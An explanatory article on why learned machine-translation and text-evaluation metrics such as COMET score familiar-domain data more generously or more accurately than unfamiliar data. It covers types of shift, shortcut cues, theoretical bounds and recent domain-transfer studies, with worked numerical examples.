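# Why learned evaluation metrics favour data like their training data, and how to test them on new domains

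## What does it mean for a metric to favour data like its training data?

A learned metric is a model that scores the quality of another model's output, such as a translation, a summary or an image caption. Its developers train it on people's ratings of earlier outputs. Researchers use such metrics to compare systems, and companies use them to decide which outputs to release without a human check. Because the training ratings come from particular kinds of text, the metric may score texts of the same kind more generously than people would. It may also agree with people better on those texts than on unfamiliar ones. Either effect can occur without the other, and they cause errors in different decisions.

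### Why people automate the scoring, and what the ratings look like

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) explain that human evaluation is reliable but expensive, so samples are often too small to show which of two systems is better. Automatic metrics can score any amount of text cheaply, but they are often biased.

Human ratings take a long time to collect. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated ten Japanese translations of each of 97 English segments, most of them about a paragraph long. Raters who saw one translation at a time took 78 seconds over each, so rating all 970 once would take about 21 hours for a single language pair. Showing three translations side by side cut the time to 54 seconds per translation.

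Most public ratings of translations come from the yearly competitions of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which has used several rating methods. In direct assessment, the rater gives each translation one number from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater marks every error with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score, generally subtracting one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Error Span Annotation (ESA) combines parts of both methods. The rater marks the errors without sorting them into categories, then sets a slider between 0 and 100%. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report that raters were told 0% means broken, 33% flawed, 66% good and 100% perfect.

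Raters differ a lot, even with that guidance. In the Japanese experiment, two people scoring the same translation differed by 17 to 20 points on average, and one person scoring the same translation twice differed from their earlier score by 8 to 14 points. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models by the Tencent Hunyuan Team, ten professional annotators each scored 651 translations between English and Chinese. The standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points. Ratings like these add noise both when a metric is trained on them and when it is tested against them.

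### Four kinds of automatic score

*Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding et al., 2024) sorts translation metrics into four types, and the same types appear in other tasks.

Surface metrics apply a fixed formula to the words or characters that an output shares with a reference, meaning a human-written answer or translation. BLEU, the best known, counts matching words and short runs of words. *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (Farea, Yang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates one of its safeguards with the reference "The dog sat on the mat" and an output that repeats "the" seven times. All seven words match a word in the reference, so a plain count gives 7/7. BLEU caps the count at two, the number of times "the" occurs in the reference, which gives 2/7. BLEU still gives no credit for synonyms, such as "physician" where the reference has "doctor".

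Embedding metrics handle synonyms better than metrics that count shared words. BERTScore runs the output and the reference through a pre-trained language model, which turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. It then matches words whose vectors point in similar directions, without using any human quality ratings.

Learned metrics such as COMET also start from a pre-trained language model, but their developers then train it on human ratings. Judges are language models that rate or compare outputs in response to instructions. A prompted judge is given only the instructions. Fine-tuned judges are also trained on judgments, so they count as learned metrics here.

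| Type | How it produces a score | Further training on human ratings | Example | Agreement with people at WMT26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface metric | Fixed formula over shared words or characters | No | chrF | 0.746 |
| Embedding metric | Similarity of word vectors | No | BERTScore | 0.677 |
| Learned metric | Network fitted to ratings | Yes | COMET-22 | 0.736 |
| Prompted judge | Language model with instructions | No | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.830 |

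The last column comes from the 2026 WMT results as *Hy-MT3* reproduces them. Each figure averages one measure for single segments and one for whole systems, over eight language pairs. A character-matching formula ranked above COMET-22, but either of two changes that year could have affected the order. WMT (2026) added several new languages, and it took its references from corrected machine translations or synthetic text, whereas earlier references came from translators working from scratch.

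### How COMET learns from ratings

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) is a metric built around XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pre-trained on text in many languages.

1. The model encodes the source sentence, the output and the reference separately. Each word receives one vector from every layer of the network.
2. A weighted average, with weights that training adjusts, merges the layers into one vector per word. A plain average over the words then gives one vector per sentence: *s* for the source, *h* for the output and *r* for the reference.
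3. COMET joins six pieces into one long vector: *h*, *r*, the element-by-element products *h*·*s* and *h*·*r*, and the absolute differences |*h* − *s*| and |*h* − *r*|. The products and differences bring out where the output departs from the source or the reference.
4. A small feed-forward network turns the long vector into a single number.
5. Training adjusts the weights to make the mean squared error, the average of (predicted score − human score)², as small as possible. During the first pass over the data only the small network changes; after that the whole model does.

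COMET is trained with squared error, which penalises scores that are too high or too low overall as well as scores that put outputs in the wrong order. The model therefore learns from its training ratings both how good the outputs tended to be and what distinguished the better ones from the worse.

Those ratings come from particular domains. A domain is a body of data with a common subject, style or source, such as news or medical abstracts. Rei and colleagues trained one model on 173,000 examples from information technology and the life sciences, and another on 12,000 customer-support chat messages. They trained a third to place the better of two news translations closer to the source and the reference. COMET-22, the version that WMT now uses as a baseline, was trained mainly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019. Data are in-distribution for a metric if they are of the same kind as its training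 set. For a metric trained on news ratings, news is in-distribution and medical abstracts are not.

### Checking a metric against people

Meta-evaluation tests a metric by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. At segment level, it checks whether the metric ranks individual outputs as people do. At system level, it averages over many outputs from each system, then checks whether the metric ranks the systems correctly. A metric can do well at one level and badly at the other. In the 2025 results of Lavie and colleagues, GPT-4.1 as a prompted judge scored higher than chrF at system level (0.849 to 0.789) but lower at segment level (0.489 to 0.554).

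The choice of agreement measure matters too. Pearson's correlation takes account of how far apart the scores lie, but a few extreme values can distort it. Rank measures use only the order. Kendall's tau is a rank measure that works on pairs of outputs:

tau = (pairs in the same order as people put them − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose people give four translations of one sentence 90, 75, 60 and 40 points, and a metric gives them 0.88, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.55. The four translations make six pairs. The metric orders five correctly and reverses one, placing the third translation (0.81) above the second (0.79). Tau is therefore (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. A perfect ranking gives 1, a fully reversed ranking gives −1, and random scores give a value near 0. Rei and colleagues used a version that counts a tie in the metric's scores as a mistake.

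Subtracting 0.20 from all four metric scores gives 0.68, 0.59, 0.61 and 0.35, but leaves tau at 0.67. A rank measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a metric with excellent published rank correlations can still give scores that are much too high or too low.

Even a good metric is unlikely to reach a tau near 1 on real segments, because human raters disagree with each other. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) report that human raters using ESA agree at only about 0.3 on a variant of Kendall's tau, so a metric that reaches 0.3 against one rater may be about as good as a second rater.

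### The two advantages, exactly

Let *m* be the metric's score for an output and *h* the human rating of the same output, both on the same scale.

**Score advantage** = mean of (*m* − *h*) on in-distribution data − mean of (*m* − *h*) on other data

**Agreement advantage** = agreement with people on in-distribution data − agreement with people on other data

A positive score advantage means that, compared with human scores, the metric's scores are more generous for familiar data than for other data. A positive agreement advantage means that the metric's rankings match people's more closely on familiar data than on other data. Either advantage can be negative, and both need careful interpretation.

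The first difficulty in measuring the score advantage is putting metric scores and human ratings on a common scale. COMET-22 gives scores between 0 and 1 and people rate from 0 to 100, but multiplying a COMET score of 0.84 by 100 does not make it equivalent to a human rating of 84. The tester has to fit one conversion and apply it to both domains. A constant error in the conversion cancels in the subtraction, but a wrong slope stretches or shrinks the result. Standardising each domain separately, so that its scores average zero, removes the difference the tester is trying to measure. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) aligns score distributions across languages, but it derives the adjustment from a dataset built to have parallel quality in every language. Without a similar guarantee, alignment can erase real differences in quality.

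The score advantage can also mislead when outputs in one domain are better than those in the other. For example, a metric might pull all its scores towards the middle by the rule *m* = 35 + 0.5*h* in every domain. If people give the news outputs 80 on average, the metric gives them 75, which is 5 too low. If people give the medical outputs 60, the metric gives them 65, which is 5 too high. The formula then gives a score advantage of −10, although the metric treats both domains the same way. The comparison therefore has to be between outputs that people rate about equally good.

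Agreement figures from two domains are not directly comparable either. Zouhar and colleagues, who found that learned metrics perform worse on biomedical text, point out that tau also depends on how many translations a test set contains and how good they are. If all the translations in one domain are within a few points of each other, noise in the human ratings largely decides their order, and every metric's tau drops. They therefore measure each metric's lead over the average of three surface metrics, which are fixed formulas not fitted to any domain. For example, if a learned metric falls from 0.35 on news to 0.25 on medical text while the surface average falls from 0.25 to 0.15, the lead is 0.10 in both domains, so the drop gives no reason to suspect the learned metric in particular. This method assumes that surface metrics work equally well in every domain, and Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge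 that their conclusions could change if that is false.

Two other problems can look like these advantages. One is duplicated items, which are test items that also appear, with their human ratings, in the metric's training set. The metric can agree more closely with human raters on these items just by memorising the ratings. The other is metric interference, which occurs when developers use the same metric, or related ones, to build a system and to evaluate it. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking may favour systems built this way.

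### A worked example

Four hypothetical systems, A to D, each translate the same number of news articles and medical abstracts. People rate each system as equally good in both domains. Metrics M and N were both trained on ratings of news translations. The figures are average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

| System | People, either domain | M, news | M, medical | N, news | N, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
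| A | 85 | 87 | 75 | 85 | 65 |
| B | 75 | 77 | 65 | 75 | 85 |
| C | 65 | 67 | 55 | 65 | 60 |
| D | 55 | 57 | 45 | 55 | 70 |
| Mean | 70 | 72 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Tau with people | | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Metric M scores news 2 points too high and medical abstracts 10 points too low. Its score advantage for news is therefore 2 − (−10) = 12 points. Its ranking is perfect in both domains, so its agreement advantage is zero.

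A hospital that uses M to choose a system for medical abstracts will correctly choose A, because the 10-point penalty applies equally to all four systems and doesn't change their ranking. But a manager who uses M to find where translation quality is weak will conclude that medical abstracts are 12 points worse than news, and may spend money fixing a problem that does not exist.

Fixed cut-offs go wrong in the same way. With a cut-off of 85 on M's averages, system A passes on news with 87 but fails on medical abstracts with 75, although people give it 85 on both. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, built a system for the 2026 WMT task of detecting translations without errors. In development, they counted a translation as error-free if people gave it at least 85 and marked no error. They had a similar worry about changes between years, because the rating method changed in 2026 and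 the best cut-off for the 2025 data might no longer fit. They preferred prompts whose results stayed fairly steady over a range of cut-offs to prompts with the best result at any single cut-off.

Pooling the domains is also a problem, because it lowers M's tau to 0.75 even though M ranks perfectly within each domain. M's eight averages form 24 pairs when the four that people rate as equal are left out, and M gets three of the 24 wrong. For instance, it places B on news (77) above A on medical abstracts (75), but people rate A 10 points higher.

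M's ranking is reliable only if the penalty is the same for every system. Suppose system B writes its medical translations in a newspaper style and so gets the 2-point bonus that M gives to news. B then scores 77 to A's 75, and the hospital buys the wrong system.

Metric N has the opposite fault. Its averages are exact in both domains, so its score advantage is zero and the manager who compares domains gets the correct answer. But on medical abstracts it orders three pairs correctly and three incorrectly, which gives a tau of 0 and an agreement advantage of 1. The hospital would pick B over A and lose 10 points of quality, and it would rate D, the worst of the four, above A.

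In real metrics too, scores can shift while the ranking of systems stays nearly the same, or the ranking can change while scores barely shift. When Zouhar and colleagues replaced the standard references with heavily paraphrased ones in their tests of COMET, the scores fell sharply but the ranking of systems hardly changed, with a tau of 0.98 between the two rankings. COMET-22 behaved more like metric N when run on a CPU at reduced numerical precision. On English–German translations, its average score rose only from 0.822 to 0.852 and its typical distance from the human ratings barely changed, from 10.4 to 10.8 points, but the share of system pairs it put in the human order fell from 88.5% to 38.5%.

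## Why does training on one dataset have this effect?

Metrics M and N were invented, but ordinary training can produce both of their faults. COMET's training minimises squared error, a method called least squares. Suppose ten training translations look alike to the metric, and people gave five of them 90 and the other five 70. If the metric predicts 80, every squared error is 100. If it predicts 90, half the squared errors are 0 and half are 400, an average of 200. The mean is always the best prediction, so with enough data and a flexible enough model the metric learns

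*m*(*x*) = the average human rating *h* of training outputs that look like *x*

where *x* is everything the metric reads: the source, the output and the reference. The average depends on the texts, raters and translation systems in the training set. Where the training set has no similar texts, the ratings put no constraint on the score.

Many developers also rescale the ratings before training. Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET trained very unstably on raw MQM scores because raters differed so much, so they expressed each score as a distance from that rater's average. A score of 0 then means average among the translations that rater saw, which may be a different quality in a domain where translations are generally better or worse.

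### Unfamiliar inputs

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but people would still give a given output the same rating. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to sort cartoons of them. Translation domains differ in a similar way. Zouhar and colleagues measured how much vocabulary each domain shares with the WMT domains, and biomedical abstracts had the lowest score at 0.436, compared with 0.486 for news and 0.582 for conversation.

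Unfamiliar inputs alone do no harm if the model can represent the true rule. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) traces this point to Shimodaira (2000). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of such problems, fitting on the original domain alone leads to the best predictor for the new one as the data grow. Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors when the model cannot represent the rule, or when the training data contain too little information about the part of it that matters.

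For example, suppose people rate translations with 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors at 100, 95, 80 and 55, but the training set contains only translations with 0 or 1 error. A straight line that subtracts 5 points per error fits the training ratings perfectly, but it predicts 85 for a translation with 3 errors, which is 30 points too high. Fitting a curve instead would not solve the problem, because many different curves pass through the two training points.

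### Raters who apply another standard

Concept shift means that people in the new domain rate the same kind of output differently. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) came close to isolating it. A new group of raters scored English–Russian translations that WMT had already rated in 2024. They used the same ESA method, with some examples of major and minor errors added to the guidelines. The new raters spent a median of about two and a half minutes on each translation, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's raters, and marked 3.34 errors per segment instead of 0.65.

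The best system's score fell from 90 to 76, and the eight systems' scores fell by about 16 points on average. A metric that reproduced the WMT ratings perfectly would therefore score these translations about 16 points too high by the new raters' standard. The ranking also changed, with one system dropping from second place to fifth, but this is weaker evidence because the WMT ratings of these segments could not reliably separate seven of the eight systems.

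The standard can also change when the guidelines stay the same. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, repeated a listening test of 187 speech systems with only the better ones. In the original test, no sample from the top 11 systems received the lowest rating, 1 out of 5. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, and one system's average fell by 1.28 points. Listeners tend to use the whole scale regardless of how good the samples are. *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024* (2024), which describes a model that predicts such ratings, calls this habit the main problem in predicting absolute scores.

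*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that no training method can anticipate an arbitrary change of standard, because the change happens outside the data that the model learns from. Such a change can also be hard to define. In *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, Chen and Xia (2026) note that the usual definition compares the ratings of the same input in both domains, so it fails where the inputs do not overlap. If the news raters never saw a medical abstract, for example, their ratings do not determine how they would have rated it. Chen and Xia instead pair each input with nearby inputs from the other domain and compare the ratings within each pair.

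### A different mix of good and bad outputs

Label shift is a change in how common each rating is, while outputs with a given rating still look the same. It matters because when the evidence about an output's quality is unclear, a metric's prediction depends on how common good outputs were in training. Zouhar and colleagues report that 45% of segments in their WMT data were free of errors, compared with 72% in their biomedical data.

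Suppose an odd word order appears in 60% of segments with errors and 30% of segments without. Among 100 WMT segments, it appears in 33 of the 55 with errors and about 13.5 of the 45 without, so 29% of the segments that contain it are error-free. The same calculation for the biomedical data gives 56%. A metric trained on the WMT mix will therefore score medical segments with odd word order too low.

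The real datasets differed by more than a label shift. Biomedical segments with errors lost 7.6 points on average, against 4.1 in WMT, but a smaller share of biomedical segments had errors. The average penalty over all segments was therefore nearly equal, at about 2.1 points for biomedical and 2.3 for WMT. Accuracy errors also made up only 18% of errors in the biomedical data, against 44% in WMT.

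A metric's agreement with human ratings also depends on the mix of good and bad translations in the dataset. Deviyani and Diaz (2025), in *Contextual Metric Meta-Evaluation by Measuring Local Metric Accuracy*, damaged translations in small ways, for example by dropping a word, and counted how often each metric scored the original above the damaged copy. For English–German, accuracy was low on translations that people had rated poor and rose almost steadily with quality. A metric could therefore look more accurate in one domain because the translations there are better. Part of the pattern may come from the method, though, since dropping one word from a badly broken sentence may not make it noticeably worse.

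### Pull towards the training average

A neural network's output often depends less on the input when that input is unlike the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. The more easily a small classifier could tell the new data from the training data, the closer the networks' predictions came to a constant. That constant was often close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input, which for squared error is the average of the training labels.

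Kang and colleagues traced the effect to the later layers of the network. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals there, so the output depended mostly on the constant terms that the network adds at each layer. They also found exceptions, such as inputs designed to fool the network. The same effect is plausible in COMET, but their experiments do not establish it, because only one of their datasets was text and none involved quality ratings.

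The earlier rule *m* = 35 + 0.5*h* is a pull of this kind, since it moves every score halfway towards 70. The ranking stays the same as long as the pull is equal for all outputs. But the gaps between scores are half as wide, so the same amount of random error in the scores will reverse more pairs.

### Cues that predict quality only in the training data

Least squares uses any feature that helps predict the training ratings, even if it has nothing to do with quality. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a shortcut if it works on data like the training set but fails elsewhere. One of the paper's examples is a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays partly by recognising which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. The model did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

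Evaluation models also rely on shortcuts. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) examines FactCC and DAE, two models trained to check whether a summary is faithful to its article. Summaries that copy long passages are usually faithful, so copying is a useful cue, but it cannot distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much. FactCC's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the amount of copying but only 0.36 with human ratings. For DAE, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.38.

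Across all pairs of summarisation systems, both models picked the more faithful system about 80% of the time. Among the faithful systems that mostly paraphrased, they were right only 38% of the time, which is worse than chance. When Durmus and colleagues trained a model so that its internal representation could not be used to predict copying, accuracy in this group reached 59%.

Length is the same kind of cue in translation. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) joined consecutive segments of professional translations, which they considered error-free, into longer and longer passages. MetricX-24 QE, a learned metric that doesn't use reference translations, scored passages of five segments 4 to 8 points lower than single segments on a 100-point scale. Long texts in its training data were rarely free of errors, so the metric had learned to associate length with errors and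 gave long passages lower scores even when they were error-free.

Larger versions of the metric were no less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments, which supports the explanation. But the explanation cannot account for every case, because prompted judges with no such training also gave long passages lower scores. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which metrics trained mainly on machine translations often gave human translations lower scores, because human wording is more varied.

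Image metrics can favour typical-looking images over correct ones. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes tests in which a metric chose between an unusual-looking image that matched the prompt and a typical-looking one that did not. PickScore, which was trained on human preferences, chose correctly in only 31% to 34% of pairs. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) reports that reward models, which score outputs during language model training, are also susceptible to misleading cues.

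### A linear example

Suppose people rate translations only by adequacy, meaning how much of the source's meaning they preserve. A metric has learned this rule:

score = 0.6 × adequacy + 0.4 × familiarity

Familiarity is how closely the wording resembles the training data. Adequacy and familiarity are both measured in standard deviations from their training averages. In the training data, they are equal for every output, so the rule reproduces the human ratings exactly. The rules "score = adequacy" and "score = familiarity" would fit equally well, so least squares does not favour any of the three. In real data, familiarity and adequacy match less closely, but familiarity still gets some weight because the metric measures adequacy imperfectly and familiarity helps predict it.

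Suppose we apply the metric to a new domain, where familiarity falls by one standard deviation and adequacy stays the same. Every output's score drops by 0.4. The table shows this case for three systems, J, K and L, and a second case where familiarity falls by 2 standard deviations for J and by 0.5 for K and L.

| System | Adequacy | Score, training domain | Score, equal fall | Score, unequal fall |
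|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| K | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| L | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With an equal fall, the metric behaves like metric M, giving scores that are too low but a correct ranking. With an unequal fall, the mean is the same 0.1, but K now scores higher than J. J might be a system that translates accurately in a style the metric has rarely seen. The order of two systems reverses when the worse one's lead in familiarity is more than 1.5 times (0.6 / 0.4) the better one's lead in adequacy. J leads K by 0.5 in adequacy, so K needs a lead of more than 0.75 in familiarity to score higher, and its lead is 1.0.

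Agreement can fall even if average familiarity stays the same. If familiarity varies as much in the new domain as before but is uncorrelated with adequacy, Pearson's correlation between the scores and the human ratings drops from 1 to 0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.4²), or about 0.83. The metric then agrees more closely with human ratings on its training domain without giving higher scores there on average.

### What theory guarantees

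The best-known mathematical result on this problem comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers that give yes-or-no answers, such as a metric that decides whether a translation is acceptable. For any classifier *g* in a given family,

target error(*g*) ≤ source error(*g*) + ½*d* + *λ*

The source is the training domain and the target is the new one. The distance *d* is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the pair disagrees in one domain and how often it disagrees in the other. The last term, *λ*, is the sum of the source and target errors of *g*\*, the classifier for which that sum is lowest. With finite samples there is also a term for sampling error.

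The proof is short. The target error of *g* is at most the target error of *g*\* plus the share of target items on which *g* and *g*\* disagree. That share is at most ½*d* higher than the share of source items on which they disagree, which is at most the sum of their source errors. If a metric is wrong on 10% of news translations, ½*d* is 0.15 and *λ* is 0.08, it is wrong on at most 33% of medical translations.

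Testers can estimate *d* without human ratings by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. They cannot estimate *λ*, which includes the effect of concept shift, this way. In the Russian experiment, both groups rated the same translations, so *d* is zero. But suppose the groups disagreed about whether 40% of the translations were acceptable. Any acceptability classifier would be wrong about each of those translations by one group's standard or the other's, so *λ* would be at least 0.40.

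For a learned metric, the bound is mainly a warning that low error on familiar data does not guarantee low error on new data. It is only an upper limit, so the actual error may be much lower, or even lower than on the source. If the family of classifiers is rich enough to separate news from medical text almost perfectly, ½*d* approaches 1 and the bound allows any error. The bound also cannot be used to predict whether the metric's scores will be too high or too low, or whether its ranking of systems will hold. Chen and Xia prove a more general bound that covers numerical scores and noisy ratings, with separate terms for covariate and concept shift, but it too limits only the size of the error.

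### Why a random test split misses all of this

Developers commonly set aside about a tenth of their rated data at random for testing, so the test items come from the same texts, raters and mix of good and bad outputs as the training items. Any cue that predicts quality in one part predicts it equally well in the other. In the linear example, the rule that gives familiarity a weight of 0.4 would have zero error on such a test, as would the rule that uses adequacy alone. Geirhos and colleagues give another example, a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the picture. It did well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions changed.

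A larger random split measures the same error more precisely, but it still doesn't show how the metric performs on new domains. A random split does detect ordinary overfitting, unless the test set contains copies of training items. Testing on a later year's data helps only partly if the subject matter stays the same, and Zouhar and colleagues point out that WMT often reuses domains such as news from year to year.

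### When the metric overrates unfamiliar data

Each cause can push scores in either direction.

| Cause | New data score too low when | New data score too high when |
|---|---|---|
| Different standard | the new raters are more lenient | the new raters are stricter |
| Different mix | good outputs are more common than in training | good outputs are rarer than in training |
| Pull towards the average | people rate the outputs above the training average | people rate them below it |
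| Misleading cue | the cue for quality is weaker | the cue for quality is stronger |

A learned metric is therefore likely to overrate a weak translation system in a new domain. The system's outputs are worse than the average translation in the training data, so any pull towards that average raises their scores. Cues that the metric learned in training can also inflate scores. A metric that associates length with errors will tend to overrate very short texts, such as the labels on buttons in an app. A faithfulness metric that relies on copying will give high scores to systems that copy whole sentences, even when they combine those sentences misleadingly.

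Two causes can also cancel each other out. Suppose a metric matches the raters' scores on news but marks medical abstracts down by 10 points because their wording is unfamiliar, and the medical raters are 10 points stricter than the news raters. The measured score advantage is then zero. If the medical raters are later replaced by raters who apply the news standard, a 10-point gap will appear even though the metric and the translations haven't changed.

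## How well do translation metrics hold up in new domains?

In 2022 the organisers of WMT's yearly metrics competition recommended learned metrics, calling them "not only better, but also robust to different domains" (quoted by Zouhar and colleagues). The competition's texts were news, social media posts, e-commerce texts and conversations. Most learned metrics had been trained on ratings of similar texts from earlier competitions, so good results there didn't show how the metrics would do on unfamiliar text. Two research teams have since collected new ratings to test this. Both found that learned metrics perform worse outside WMT's domains, but the size of the drop depends heavily on how one measures it.

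### Biomedical abstracts

Zouhar and colleagues used translations of biomedical abstracts that 21 systems produced for a 2021 competition. Forty-six linguists with experience in the field rated them under MQM, giving about 25,000 ratings across 11 language pairs. The existing references might have come from non-native speakers or machine translation, so the team commissioned new ones, had other linguists mark the errors, and had another group fix them.

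The team compared each metric's lead over three surface metrics (BLEU, chrF and TER) on WMT's 2022 ratings with its lead on the biomedical ratings. TER counts the edits that turn an output into the reference. The table gives the average of the surface metrics and six of the other metrics, with the leads calculated from the published taus.

| Metric | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Lead, WMT | Lead, biomedical |
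|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three surface metrics | 0.142 | 0.168 | | |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| Prism, source version | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |
| GEMBA (prompted judge) | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |
| COMET-21 | 0.309 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| COMET-22 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |

All seven learned metrics in the study agreed less well with people on biomedical text than on WMT text, and their average lead shrank from 0.145 to 0.051. BLEURT, another learned metric, fell behind the surface metrics. BERTScore and Prism improved in raw tau. Neither is trained on ratings of translations. The source version of Prism scores a translation by the probability a translation model assigns to it, given the source. GEMBA lost all of its lead, and Zouhar and colleagues could not determine why because the developers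 of the underlying language model had not published its training data.

COMET still had the highest tau of any metric on biomedical text, but by a small margin. COMET-21 beat the source version of Prism by 0.188 on WMT text but by only 0.017 on biomedical text.

### What COMET was missing

The team then retrained COMET in several ways on three language pairs. COMET trains in two stages, first on direct assessments and then on MQM ratings, both from WMT. If long training on WMT data destroyed an early ability to score biomedical text, COMET's tau on that text would start high and fall sharply. After one pass over the direct assessments, tau was 0.324 on WMT text and 0.282 on biomedical text. After eight further passes over the MQM ratings, the figures were 0.323 and 0.270. COMET was weaker on biomedical text from the start, so stopping its training earlier would not have helped much.

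Improving the pre-trained model did not help COMET either. The team trained XLM-RoBERTa further on biomedical text and rebuilt both BERTScore and COMET on it. BERTScore improved, so the model had evidently learned something useful about biomedical language, but COMET did not benefit from this after its training on WMT ratings.

Training on biomedical ratings improved COMET's tau on biomedical text from 0.287 to 0.313 with 1,000 ratings and to 0.328 with 6,000, averaged over eight training runs. The first thousand ratings brought almost two-thirds of the gain, which shows that COMET's design can cope with such text. But the extra ratings came from the same pool of raters and systems as the test ratings, so COMET may have learned the raters' standard and the mix of good and bad outputs as well as the subject.

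The study covered one new domain. It tested metrics only on single segments, because too few systems had entered the biomedical competition to compare system rankings. The results therefore don't show whether a hospital could trust COMET to choose between translation systems.

### The same raters and systems in three domains

The WMT and biomedical ratings also came from different raters scoring different systems, and any of these differences can change tau. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) removes these differences. For each of three language pairs (English to German, Korean and Chinese), the same systems translated texts from three domains, and the raters for all three domains came from the same small group. The dataset contains 18,800 ESA annotations, and at least two people rated every translation.

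| | News (WMT 2023) | Medicines documents | Plant logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human score | 83.8 | 80.9 | 65.1 |
| Errors per segment | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Share of errors that are major | 27% | 41% | 58% |

The logs are notes, full of abbreviations and jargon, that shift workers in pharmaceutical and chemical plants write about incidents and handovers. They belong to companies and have never been public, so no language model should have seen them in training. The medicines documents come from the European Medicines Agency. Schmidt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise text like the logs and used it to keep only the agency's sentences that resembled the logs.

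New domains often lack references, so all the metrics in the study use only the source and the translation. Three were learned metrics trained to predict scores: xCOMET, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. Schmidt and colleagues usually report the average of the three, and "the score-trained metrics" below means that average. Remedy, a fourth learned metric, was trained on pairs of translations where people preferred one to the other. The fifth metric was GEMBA, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. GPT-4o was also one of the translation systems, and it dates from 2024, so these results are a poor guide to the judges available in late 2026.

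### Counting ties and confidence

For single segments, Schmidt and colleagues used tie-aware pairwise accuracy. It compares two translations of the same source at a time and gives credit if the metric and the rater put them in the same order or both call them equal:

accuracy = (*C* + *T*ₘₕ) / (*C* + *D* + *T*ₘ + *T*ₕ + *T*ₘₕ)

*C* is the number of pairs that the metric and the rater put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. *T*ₘ counts pairs that only the metric ties, *T*ₕ pairs that only the rater ties, and *T*ₘₕ pairs that both tie. Metric scores have many decimal places and almost never match exactly, so the tester treats differences below a threshold as ties and picks the threshold that gives the best accuracy.

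For example, suppose a rater gives four translations 100, 100, 90 and 70, and a metric gives them 0.91, 0.90, 0.87 and 0.60. The metric orders five of the six pairs correctly but gives different scores to the two translations the rater tied, so its accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. If differences of up to 0.02 count as ties, its accuracy is 1.

To test how well metrics compare whole systems, the team used soft pairwise accuracy, which accounts for how strong the evidence is. For each pair of systems, a statistical test on the human ratings gives a p-value that is close to 0 if the ratings clearly favour the first system, close to 1 if they clearly favour the second, and around 0.5 if they favour neither. The same test on the metric's scores gives a second p-value.

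soft pairwise accuracy = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|)

If the human p-value for a pair of systems is 0.03, a metric with a p-value of 0.10 scores 0.93 on that pair, and a metric with a p-value of 0.90 scores 0.13. A metric that does not distinguish the two systems scores about 0.5 on pairs where the human raters are certain.

### Stable on segments, weaker on systems

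The metrics looked robust on single segments. For English–Chinese, the accuracy of the score-trained metrics rose from 0.60 on news to 0.62 on plant logs, and Remedy's rose from 0.62 to 0.69. The GPT-4o judge stayed at 0.47 to 0.48 in all three domains for German and Korean. In every domain and language pair, at least one metric came within about 0.05 of the agreement between two human raters. On German news, Remedy agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other (0.58 versus 0.55).

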